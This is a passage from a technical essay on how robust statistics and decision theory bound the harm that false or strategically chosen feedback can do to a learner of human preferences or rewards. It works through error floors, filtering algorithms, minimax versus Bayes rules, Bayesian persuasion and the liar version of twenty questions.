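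The two terms are equal when n = d/ε². With 100 features, that is about 1,000,000 answers if 1% of them are false, 40,000 if 5% are, and 10,000 if 10% are, though the constant factors could shift these figures considerably. Where the terms are equal, doubling the data reduces the squared error by a quarter, and halving the fraction of false answers reduces it by about 38%. With four times as much data, the reductions would be 10% and 60%. A developer with a large data set therefore gains more by excluding false answers than by collecting more data.

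With more features, it takes more feedback to reach this point, because extra features increase the chance error but, with the best estimator, hardly affect the floor. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) cites Chen and Tyler's exact formula for the worst bias of Tukey's median. At 10% contamination, this bias is 0.28 standard deviations whether there are two features or a thousand. However, Tukey's median is impractical to compute with more than a few features, and some faster methods have a floor that rises with the number of features.

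If the adversary can falsify only a fixed number of answers, ε shrinks as honest feedback arrives and the second term disappears. The false answers don't slow learning much if there are fewer than about √(dn) of them. With 100 features and a million items, that limit is about 10,000.

### The Kearns-Li threshold

Some learners have to find a rule that sorts cases into yes and no, for example acceptable and unacceptable answers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much contamination such a learner can tolerate. With probability ε, an adversary who knows the true rule replaces the next example with anything at all. For the learner to reach an error rate below τ regardless of which cases are common, they prove that ε must be less than

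τ/(1 + τ)

To reach an error rate of 10%, a learner thus needs contamination below 9.1%, however many examples it sees. By contrast, learners for many kinds of rules can tolerate random mislabeling at any rate below 50%.

The proof uses two rules that disagree about only two cases, u and w. Under the first rule, u is acceptable and w is not, and the second rule reverses this. When the first rule is true, u makes up a share τ of the acceptable cases, and the adversary presents w as acceptable whenever it gets the chance. The learner then sees u with probability (1 − ε)τ and w with probability ε. When the second rule is true, the adversary does the reverse, and the two probabilities swap. They are equal when ε = τ/(1 + τ), so the examples labeled acceptable have the same distribution under both rules. The adversary treats the unacceptable examples in the same way. A learner that picks the wrong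 rule misjudges a share τ of the acceptable cases.

If a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, the threshold implies an error of at least ε/(1 − ε), the same expression as in the indistinguishability argument. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the best achievable error at 2ε when the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. With 10% contamination, the two limits are about 11% and 20%. Both apply to learners that give a fixed verdict on each case, and a learner that randomizes its verdicts can do better.

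These limits assume unlimited computing power. Against practical algorithms, an adversary can gain far more than a factor of two by choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for any factor r there are learning problems where a fast algorithm can tolerate some rate of corruption if the corrupted examples are picked at random, but no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at even 1/r of that rate if the adversary picks them. This result applies when the examples come from a known distribution. When the algorithm has to work for every distribution, the two kinds of corruption are nearly equivalent.

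Even below the Kearns-Li threshold, learning can take many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if contamination is Δ below the threshold, the learner needs at least on the order of τ/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D measures how varied the candidate rules are. For a target error of 10%, the first term is about 1,000 when contamination is one percentage point below the threshold, and about 100,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

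## How the cost grows with the number of features and the coverage of the data

Tukey's median keeps the error floor low but is impractical with many features. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a related method whose running time grows like 2ᵈ for d features, or about 10³⁰ for 100 features. The obvious shortcuts are fast but have a much higher error floor.

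### Why one-dimensional remedies fail

One shortcut is to take the median of each feature separately. With 10% contamination, an adversary can shift every median by 0.14 standard deviations by making the bad items high on all features at once. The estimate's distance from the truth is then 0.14√d, or 1.4 with 100 features and 4.4 with 1,000, compared with 0.28 for Tukey's median. In general the error is of order ε√d, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that most natural ways of extending the median to many features have the same problem.

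Another shortcut, discarding items that lie unusually far from the mean, can miss bad items. An honest item with 100 independent features typically lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean, because its deviations on all the features add up. An adversary can place bad items at the same distance by setting every feature one standard deviation above its mean. Checking single features or the total distance does not detect these items, but if they make up 10% of the data, they move the average by one standard deviation on every feature.

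### Filtering

Bad items like these do damage only because they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel. Their alignment also increases the variance along their shared direction, from 1 to about 10 in the example. More generally, if a share ε of the items moves the average by δ, those items must lie about δ/ε out in that direction, which adds at least about δ²/ε to the variance.

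Ilias Diakonikolas and five coauthors used this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), which introduced filtering. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the average of the data and its covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is about what honest data would have, return the average and stop.
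4. Otherwise, measure how far each item lies from the average along that direction.
5. Find a distance beyond which there are far more items than honest data would have, and remove everything beyond it.
6. Return to step 1 with the remaining items.

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with small enough contamination and enough data, step 5 can always find a cut-off for which fewer than a third of the removed items are honest. Each round therefore leaves cleaner data, and overall the filter discards less than half as many honest items as bad ones. The filter doesn't have to catch every bad item, because an adversary who stays below the limit in step 3 can move the average only slightly. For example, if the filter accepts a variance of up to 1.25, an adversary who adds 10% bad items can move the average by only about 0.2, whatever the number of features.

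The resulting error is of order ε√log(1/ε), even against an adversary who inspects the data and replaces chosen items. Ignoring constants, this is about 1.5 times the order-ε floor at 10% contamination and about 2.1 times at 1%. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) shows that filtering needs about d/ε² items, up to logarithmic factors. A slow method needs about as many, so using the faster one requires hardly any extra data for this problem.

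The filter also loses little efficiency on clean data. No direction has excess variance, so with enough items the filter stops at step 3 and returns the ordinary average. But it needs as input how much honest data varies. Estimating that from contaminated data takes about d²/ε² items, which for 100 features is 100 times as many as the filter needs when the variation is already known.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested their filter on data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 features, using 1,000 items per feature. The filter's error was almost the same as that of an average over the honest items alone, while the errors of the ordinary average, simple pruning and a version of the median grew with the number of features. The researchers also added noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The filter removed most of the noise but also some real people, particularly from Eastern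 Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey. In preference data, a filter could similarly remove a small group with unusual but sincere tastes.

### When fast methods need more data

Fast methods need more data than slow ones once the problem has more structure. Suppose that only k of the d averages differ from zero, and the learner doesn't know which. With clean data it can compute all the averages and keep the k largest, which needs about k·log d items for a fixed accuracy. With contamination, a slow exhaustive search needs about k·log(d)/ε² items to reach an error near the floor, but the best fast algorithms need about k²·log(d)/ε². For a million features, 100 of which matter, and 10% contamination, the exhaustive search needs roughly 140,000 items and the fast algorithms need roughly 14 million, ignoring constant factors.

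Brennan and Bresler (2020) give evidence that this gap is real in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*. They show that a fast algorithm that needs substantially fewer than k² items would also solve a version of the planted clique problem, which is to detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. Computer scientists conjecture that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small enough. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) gives nearly the same limit for algorithms that use the data only through averages of chosen functions, as many standard methods do.

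None of this proves the gaps unconditionally. Researchers often predict such gaps by checking whether low-degree polynomials of the data can solve the task. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, considers it an open philosophical question how much we learn when they cannot. The method can also give wrong predictions, as *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports for one robust estimation task.

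Linear regression, in which a learner estimates weights from features and numerical ratings, is closer to reward learning. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the learner doesn't know the features' variances and correlations. A slow method can reduce the error to order ε with about d/ε² observations, while fast methods that come close to that error need about d²/ε². The paper's fast algorithm needs only about d/ε⁴ observations, so it scales better with the number of features, but its error is of order √(εκ), where the condition number κ is the features' largest variance in any direction divided by their smallest. With 1% contamination and κ = 4, √(εκ) is 0.2, compared with about 0.05 for the fast methods that need d²/ε² observations.

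Adil and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms need about d² observations to do better. But their bound shrinks exponentially as 1/ε grows, so it is more convincing for heavy contamination than for 1% contamination.

Labelers usually can't change which options they compare, only what they answer. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, find that this restriction in principle helps the learner a lot. If the features are clean and every rating has the same probability ε of being false, there is an estimator with no error floor. It relies on observations with extreme feature values. False answers can shift the typical rating by only a limited amount, and this shift causes a smaller error in the weight when the feature value is more extreme.

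In practice the gain is tiny. With 100 features and 10% contamination, halving the part of the error that comes from false ratings takes about 500,000 observations, and halving it again takes about 90 billion, ignoring constant factors. The estimator also requires an exhaustive search, and the paper gives evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve an error below order ε. If an adversary can choose which ratings to falsify, the error floor returns, presumably because the adversary can target the extreme observations.

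### Too few answers per weight

With only a few observations per weight, contamination can ruin an estimate even if the adversary isn't pushing it anywhere in particular. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, study linear regression with Huber's estimator when there are m observations for each weight. The bad errors are unrelated to the features, so they don't bias the weights but do make them noisier. With the best choice of clipping point, the worst-case variance of an estimated weight is

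1 / (I − 1/m)

where I is the Fisher information per observation, a measure of how much one observation reveals, under the least informative contamination. It equals 1 for clean data and falls as contamination rises. Once it reaches 1/m, the worst-case variance is infinite. In the table, which follows from this formula, a variance of 1 corresponds to clean data with very many observations per weight.

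| Share of bad errors | Very many observations per weight | 20 per weight | 5 per weight | 2 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 3.38 |
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.61 | 2.12 | 5.84 |
| 15% | 1.75 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 13.9 |
| 18.75% | 1.97 | 2.19 | 3.25 | 136 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 2.28 | 3.46 | infinite |

The variance becomes infinite at 19.24% contamination with two observations per weight, and the same formula gives about 46% with five. Huber had mentioned that crystallographers advise keeping more than five observations per parameter, which Donoho and Montanari call very good advice.

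They also simulated 500 observations and 250 weights. At 5% contamination, the standard error stayed below 1.9 even when the bad errors were 100 times the normal size. At 18.75% contamination, it rose from 2.0 to 37.9 as the bad errors grew from twice to 100 times the normal size. The formula's maximum at that level is 11.7, and the simulation probably exceeded it because a sample of 500 often contains more than 19.24% bad errors by chance.

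Collecting more answers per weight solves this problem but does not lower an error floor. Reward models built on large language models usually have far more weights than comparisons to train on, so this theory does not cover them.

### Coverage

If the data set is fixed, poor coverage of a topic also makes that topic easy to attack, even when the overall share of false answers is very low. Suppose 5% of the comparisons concern medical questions. An attacker who can rewrite 1% of the whole data set can then rewrite one in five of the medical comparisons. Flipping one in ten is enough to erase a 60–40 preference, so the attacker needs to change only half a percent of the data set.

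Mandal and colleagues developed methods for this situation. In their setting, people compare sequences of actions, and the reward is again a weighted sum of features. Their main method has three stages.

The learner starts with a trimmed likelihood. It looks for the reward weights and the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the best fit. The developer has to supply ε, the share to leave out. Finding the best pair is hard in general, so the algorithm fits the weights, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that those weights make least probable, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. If the attacker may have altered the features as well as the picks, the algorithm filters the features first.

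With poor coverage, many reward functions fit the data about equally well, so the learner next builds a confidence set of every reward function whose fit is within a margin of the estimate's. The margin has one part that shrinks as data accumulates and another, proportional to ε√d, that does not.

The learner then chooses a pessimistic policy, the one with the highest worst-case value across the reward functions in the set. It measures value relative to some reference behavior, since comparisons provide information only about differences in value. Behavior that the data barely cover can have a very low value under some reward function in the set, so the learner tends to avoid it. The margin that allows for lies is just as wide when every answer is honest, so the learner may pass up good behavior even then.

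The guarantees limit how much value the learner loses compared with a target policy, usually the best one. They depend on how well the data cover the relevant behavior:

| Coverage condition | Loss grows like | Factor at ε = 1%, before constants | Reduction in ε that halves the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparisons vary enough in every direction (uniform coverage) | nearly ε | 0.01 | to 1/2 |
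| The data cover the directions that matter for the target policy, and cover its average features especially well | √ε | 0.1 | to 1/4 |
| The data cover the directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | to 1/16 |

Under uniform coverage the learner can skip the confidence set and use the trimmed estimate. The word "nearly" refers to a substantial extra factor in the bound, e^√log(1/ε). At 1% contamination this factor is about 8.6 and turns 0.01 into 0.086, which is hardly better than the 0.1 in the second row. At 0.01% contamination the two values are 0.002 and 0.01, so uniform coverage helps mainly when very few answers are false. The bound also grows as coverage gets thinner, and it applies only if the paper's measure of coverage is at least five times ε.

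The number of comparisons required grows like d⁴/ε² for the second row and d⁵/ε³ for the third. With 100 features and 1% contamination, these come to 10¹² and 10¹⁶, ignoring constant factors. Mandal and colleagues can prove the guarantee for these amounts, but a learner might do well with far fewer comparisons.

### Are the worse rates necessary?

All three guarantees are upper bounds, so the actual loss could be smaller. The fourth root in particular seems to come from the method. The algorithm searches the confidence set using an existing robust learning routine, which returns the value of the best policy under a given reward function but not how that value changes with the reward function. The algorithm has to estimate the change by trying slightly different reward functions. Small changes magnify the routine's error, which is of order √ε, and large ones give a poor estimate of the local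 slope. The best compromise leaves an error of about √(√ε) = ε^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues call this rate suboptimal, and they get √ε in the second row with a new routine that also returns the slope.

Better analysis has improved rates before. For a weaker kind of corruption, an earlier paper on training a model directly on comparisons bounded the loss at a rate of 1/n^(1/4), where n is the amount of data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves this to 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times as much.

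It is less clear whether √ε can be improved. In some problems it can't. Suppose a quantity is usually zero but equals 10 in 1% of cases, so its average is 0.1. An adversary who can replace 1% of the data can erase all of those cases, and the learner then can't tell the average from zero. The resulting error is 0.1, which is √ε when ε is 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε when the learner knows only a limit on the variance. Mandal and colleagues assume bounded features, so this example doesn't settle whether √ε can be improved in their case.

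The routine they build on comes from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which treats learners that observe rewards directly. Its error is also of order √ε when the data cover only what the target policy does, and it requires knowing ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a lower bound proportional to dε for such learners. Some loss proportional to both the corrupted share and the number of features is therefore unavoidable, but the bound does not show whether the loss has to be as large as √ε.

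Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, find the same pattern with several interacting agents, each with its own reward function. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. If the data cover everything, an agent's possible gain from deviating is nearly proportional to ε, which they describe as optimal. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the deviations of single agents from it, the bound on this gain is of order √ε. They say this matches earlier results for one agent but don't claim it is optimal, so whether it can be improved appears to be an open question. The algorithms for both cases take too long to run in practice. For a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices, they keep the √ε rate with a much faster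 algorithm.

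## Choosing between average-case and worst-case performance

Guarantees against contaminated data limit the damage that the worst adversary can do. A developer who expects little manipulation might prefer a learner that does better in ordinary conditions, even if a rare attack would do more damage. Suppose one learner loses 1 unit of value when everyone is honest and 10 when somebody attacks, while another loses 2 either way. If attacks are rare, the first learner usually loses less, but its maximum loss is higher.

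### Bayes and minimax rules

A Bayes rule minimizes the average loss under a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world before the data arrive. A minimax rule minimizes the largest expected loss in any state, so it needs no prior. In the example, the minimax rule selects the learner that always loses 2. The Bayes rule selects the other learner if the prior probability of an attack is below one in nine.

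The main argument for Bayes rules comes from Leonard Savage. He proved in 1954 that people whose preferences among uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions choose as if they assigned probabilities to the possible states and maximized expected utility. His proof doesn't show that those probabilities are accurate. The argument for minimax rules assumes that the developer has no sensible way to choose a prior, or faces an opponent who knows the rule and picks the state in which it performs worst. Such an opponent is realistic when attackers look for weak targets. The chance of an attack may then be far above one in nine for the vulnerable learner and near zero for the robust one. A Bayesian who accounts for this will also choose the robust learner.

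When no adversary is choosing the worst case, a minimax rule can give up a lot of accuracy for a little protection. Suppose a learner estimates the share of people who prefer option A from 100 honest answers, and the loss is the squared error. The observed share has a typical error of 5 percentage points if people are evenly split and 3 points if 90% prefer the same option. The minimax rule adds ten imaginary answers, five for each option, which makes the typical error 4.5 points whatever the true share is. This lowers the largest typical error by half a point but raises the error at 90% agreement by a point and a half. The observed share is more accurate whenever fewer than 29% or more than 71% of people prefer A.

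This minimax rule is also the Bayes rule for a prior under which the true share typically lies within about 15 points of an even split. With 10,000 answers, the rule adds 100 imaginary ones, and the matching prior narrows to about 5 points. A prior that changes with the sample size is hard to defend as a belief about people, because their opinions don't depend on how many answers a learner plans to collect.

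### Capping the worst-case loss

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance. The developer decides how far the largest expected loss may exceed the minimax value, then picks the rule within that limit that has the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from past experience. An allowance of zero leaves only minimax rules, and an unlimited allowance gives the ordinary Bayes rule.

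To see how much such a cap reduces average accuracy, suppose that people's liking for formal language varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A new labeler's answers give a reading of that person's preference, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The Bayes estimate gives equal weight to the reading and the average of 0, so it is half the reading. Its squared error, averaged over people, is 0.5, compared with 1 for the reading alone. But for a person whose true preference is θ, the estimate's expected squared error is (1 + θ²)/4, which has no upper limit and is 4.25 for someone four standard deviations from the average. The reading alone would be more accurate, on average, for the roughly 8% of people with the most unusual preferences.

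In 1971, Efron and Morris suggested a simple remedy called the limited-translation estimator. It follows the Bayes estimate but never moves more than a chosen distance from the reading. It gives up some average-case performance to improve the worst case, as the exact solution to Hodges and Lehmann's problem does, but the two estimators are different. The figures below follow from the example's assumptions.

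| Largest allowed shift from the reading | Average squared error | Share of the Bayes rule's gain kept | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plain reading) | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 72% | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 87% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 94% | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 99% | 3.25 |
| no limit (the Bayes rule) | 0.50 | 100% | unlimited |

A cap of 1 thus gives up only 6% of the Bayes rule's advantage and puts a firm limit on the worst case. But that worst case is a sincere person with very unusual tastes, and the cap makes lies more effective. For a reading of 10, the Bayes estimate is 5 and the capped estimate is 9. The capped estimate is much better if the reading is sincere and much worse if it is false. Protection against false readings requires the opposite, a limit on how far a reading can pull the estimate away from 0, much as Huber's estimator limits the pull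 of distant readings. A single reading isn't enough to determine which kind of protection is needed.

A learner that estimates many similar quantities at once can estimate its prior from the readings instead of guessing it. The James–Stein estimator of 1961 pulls all the readings toward a common value by an amount calculated from the readings. With ten quantities like the one above, its average error is only 20% higher than that of a Bayes rule that knows the spread in advance, according to the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. James and Stein proved that for three or more quantities, the estimator's expected total squared error is lower than that of the plain readings, whatever the true values are. A learner can therefore improve its average total error without making the worst-case total error worse.

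Pooling lowers the total error but raises the error for unusual individuals. The chapter describes a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. The James–Stein estimator lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the outlying value, from 1.08 to 2.04. A value learner that pools feedback in this way will tend to make larger errors about people whose tastes differ from everyone else's.

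Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used both methods to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their first 45 times at bat. The James–Stein estimator moved each player's figure 79% of the way to the group average, which reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. In theory, the largest expected squared error for a single player can reach 4.60 times that of his plain average. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations on how far each figure can move lowers this to 1.52 times and keeps 80% of the overall savings. The textbook chapter gives a looser cap of one standard deviation, which keeps about 90% of the savings.

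The cap improved the estimate for Clemente, a player already known to be exceptional. He began the season at .400 and then hit .346. His James–Stein estimate was .290 and his capped estimate was .351. Munson began at .178 and then hit .316. He was unlucky at the start rather than unusual, so the cap worsened his estimate from .244 to .218. His error was the largest under every method, so the cap increased the worst actual error, although it reduces the worst expected error.

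### When free information helps

Discarding suspicious feedback seems to conflict with a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds the same idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and also mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

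The proof relies on the learner having to pick one option for all cases without the information, but being able to pick a different option for each possible finding with it. The informed learner could still pick the original option every time, so the information can't make it worse off in expectation. The expected gain, called the value of information, is zero if one option is best whatever the learner finds out, and positive otherwise.

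Suppose A has a 60% chance of being the better of two options, and a labeler who knows more than the learner is right 80% of the time. Following the labeler raises the learner's accuracy from 60% to 80%. If the labeler were right only 55% of the time, A would still be more likely to be the better option even after the labeler answered B, so the answer would not help. A labeler who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time if the learner knows this and does the opposite, so lying alone is not a reason to ignore a source.

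Good's theorem requires the learner to assign probabilities to how the source's answers relate to the truth, and the gain in the theorem is the learner's expected gain under those probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, consider a learner without such probabilities. In their example, a doctor who has to decide between flu and tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighborhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which.

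Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time, whatever the link between address and disease. A doctor who relies on the address could be wrong every time if the link were the reverse of the one assumed. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address is the minimax choice. Their result requires that any link is possible, that the doctor assigns no probabilities to the links, and that the harm of an error depends only on the disease.

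They also find that taking the address into account can make a cautious doctor less accurate. Whichever neighborhood the doctor hears, the probability of tuberculosis could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The most cautious response is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time, while ignoring the address is wrong only a third of the time.

Assigning equal probabilities to everything unknown doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the overall rate of tuberculosis is 45%, and the doctor starts with a uniform prior over what share of patients with each disease come from each of two neighborhoods. After one tuberculosis case from one neighborhood, the doctor's probability that the next patient from there has tuberculosis rises to 52%, enough to change the diagnosis. If address and disease are unrelated, the doctor would have done better to ignore the address. With enough cases, the doctor's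 estimates converge on the truth.

A value learner usually knows more about its labelers than this doctor knows about neighborhoods. Even a rough limit on the share of false answers rules out the most damaging links, so the learner can then benefit from using the answers.

### True evidence chosen to mislead

A source can also manipulate a learner that understands it perfectly, even without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

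Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. With a fully revealing investigation, the judge would have convicted only the guilty 30%, and with no investigation, the judge would have convicted no one.

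The judge decides correctly 70% of the time, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones. Acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence would also be correct 70% of the time. This agrees with Good's theorem, because acquittal is among the judge's best options after either result. The information is therefore worth exactly zero to the judge, and the whole benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

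A filter for false statements would remove nothing here. Someone who chooses which questions labelers answer could similarly steer a value learner using only sincere answers. A learner that ignores a source loses the value of that source's information. In the prosecutor's case that value is zero, however much evidence there is.

The judge does worse than that if the prosecutor can hide results and the judge doesn't suspect it. Suppose a forensic test incriminates 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, with independent errors. A prosecutor who secretly repeats it up to ten times can get at least one incriminating result for 65% of innocent defendants and nearly all guilty ones. A judge who thinks there was only one test convicts 76% of defendants and is right 54% of the time. The judge would have done better to ignore the results, even though every one the prosecutor showed was genuine.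 A judge who knew about the repeats would put the probability of guilt at 40% after an incriminating result and would acquit.

One defense is to demand stronger evidence. If the judge can commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, and the prosecutor knows this, the prosecutor has to design an investigation that meets the standard. The table compares this defense with a single run of the forensic test, which nobody can adjust.

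| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Convictions when the prosecutor designs the investigation | Judge right when the prosecutor designs the investigation | Judge right with the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% | 70% |
| The judge ignores all evidence | 0% | 70% | 70% |

Raising the standard from 50% to 75% doesn't reduce accuracy with the fixed test, since a defendant it incriminates is guilty with probability 79%. A standard of 90% is stricter than the test can meet, so the judge acquits everyone and accuracy falls by 20 points. Raising the standard to resist manipulation therefore reduces accuracy only when the standard exceeds what honest evidence can meet.

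Such a commitment is hard to keep if the judge cares only about being right, because it means acquitting people who are probably guilty. It is easy for a judge who considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Lauwers and Van Cayseele (2018), in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?*, point out that the original model omits the innocent people whom the prosecutor's scheme convicts, and that the outcome may change if the judge cares about them.

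### Assuming that people are teaching

Honest people also choose what to show a learner, often to help it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study whether a learner should rely on this. A literal person does what they prefer, while a pedagogic person picks the behavior that best reveals their preferences. A literal learner assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes they are pedagogic.

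In one example, a robot watches someone walk and infers whether walking on grass is acceptable. If it isn't, the person takes the pavement. If it is, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially thinks both possibilities equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement once. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability at 67% and needs seven such walks in total to reach 99%.

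The pedagogic robot's speed depends on its assumption about people. If grass is fine but the person is literal, there is a 50% chance that a single walk will make the pedagogic robot certain of the wrong answer. The literal robot will be 99% sure of the wrong answer after seven walks only if all seven are on the pavement, and the chance of that is less than 1%. Somebody who wants to keep the robot off the grass can mislead either robot by staying on the pavement, but it takes one walk to make the pedagogic robot certain and seven to make the literal robot 99% sure.

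Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for tasks in which the person and the learner share the same goal. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a pedagogic person with a pedagogic learner
2. a pedagogic person with a literal learner
3. a literal person with a literal learner
4. a literal person with a pedagogic learner

The proof has three steps. First, when the person is pedagogic, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one because its assumption about the person is correct. Second, when the learner is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because teaching, by definition, never makes the result worse. Third, when the person is literal, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one because the literal learner's assumption is correct.

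A literal learner is therefore the minimax choice, but wrongly choosing it can reduce performance more than wrongly choosing a pedagogic learner. If the four combinations scored 100, 60, 55 and 50, wrongly assuming that people are literal would lose 40 points, while wrongly assuming that they are pedagogic would lose 5. A Bayesian would then choose the pedagogic learner if the probability that people are teaching were above 11%. The ranking assumes that people share the learner's goal, so it doesn't cover people who want to mislead the learner.

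Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from 60 people who moved through a grid toward a goal. The grid had tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or lost the person points. The learner had to infer from a person's route which colors were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. As predicted, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal learner did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach.

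Part of the reason seems to be that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate, so the mix can't fully explain its poor results with real people. Those people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

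Predicting people's behavior better may not help a learner infer their preferences. Milli and Dragan found that a blend of the two models predicted the would-be teachers' behavior far better than either alone, yet a learner that used it inferred the safe colors no more accurately. They also constructed a case where the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring preferences. That case depends on a wrong prior, which treats two preferences as equally common when one appears twice as often in the data. Even with the right prior, a model can predict better by capturing habits unrelated to preferences, such as how often people double back, and still be wrong about the choices that reveal what they want.

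## Learning by asking questions when some answers are false

A learner that chooses its own questions can check a suspicious answer by asking a related question, which a fixed data set doesn't allow. Mathematicians have worked out how many extra questions this checking takes in a version of twenty questions where the person answering may lie.

### Twenty questions with a liar

Alfréd Rényi introduced this game in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam posed it again in his 1976 autobiography. In Ulam's version, quoted in *Probabilistic Variants of Rényi-Ulam Game and Many-Valued Logic* (Marini and Montagna, 2005), one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the answers are honest, 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the number of candidates and 2²⁰ is just over a million. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if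 the first player may lie once or twice.

A counting argument gives a lower limit. Suppose there are n possible numbers, the questioner asks q questions, and the answerer may lie up to k times. For each number, there is one way to answer without lying, q ways to lie once, q(q − 1)/2 ways to lie twice, and so on. If two different numbers could lead to the same string of answers, the questioner couldn't tell them apart, so every combination of a number and a lie pattern needs its own string. Only 2^q strings exist, so a questioner who wants to be certain needs

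2^q ≥ n × (number of ways to lie at most k times in q answers)

With a million numbers and one lie, 24 questions would require 25 million strings of answers, but there are only 16.8 million. With 25 questions, 26 million are required and there are 33.6 million, so the lower limit is 25 questions. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 29 for two lies. Mathematicians have found strategies that reach these limits. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (Cicalese and Rossi, 2017) states that, for each number of lies, the questioner can reach the limit for all but finitely many values of n that are powers of two.

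Osthus and Watkinson (2008), in *A simple solution to Ulam’s liar game with one lie*, give a short strategy for one lie. A variant of it works as follows:

1. Ask about each of the number's 20 binary digits. One candidate now fits all the answers, and 20 others contradict exactly one answer each.
2. Ask whether the number is the leading candidate or one of five chosen others. If the answer is no, 16 candidates remain, each of which implies that the lie has already happened. The remaining answers must be true, so four more questions are enough.
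3. If the answer was yes, six candidates remain. Ask whether the number is the leading one. A second yes settles it. After a no, the lie has again already happened, and three more questions are enough.

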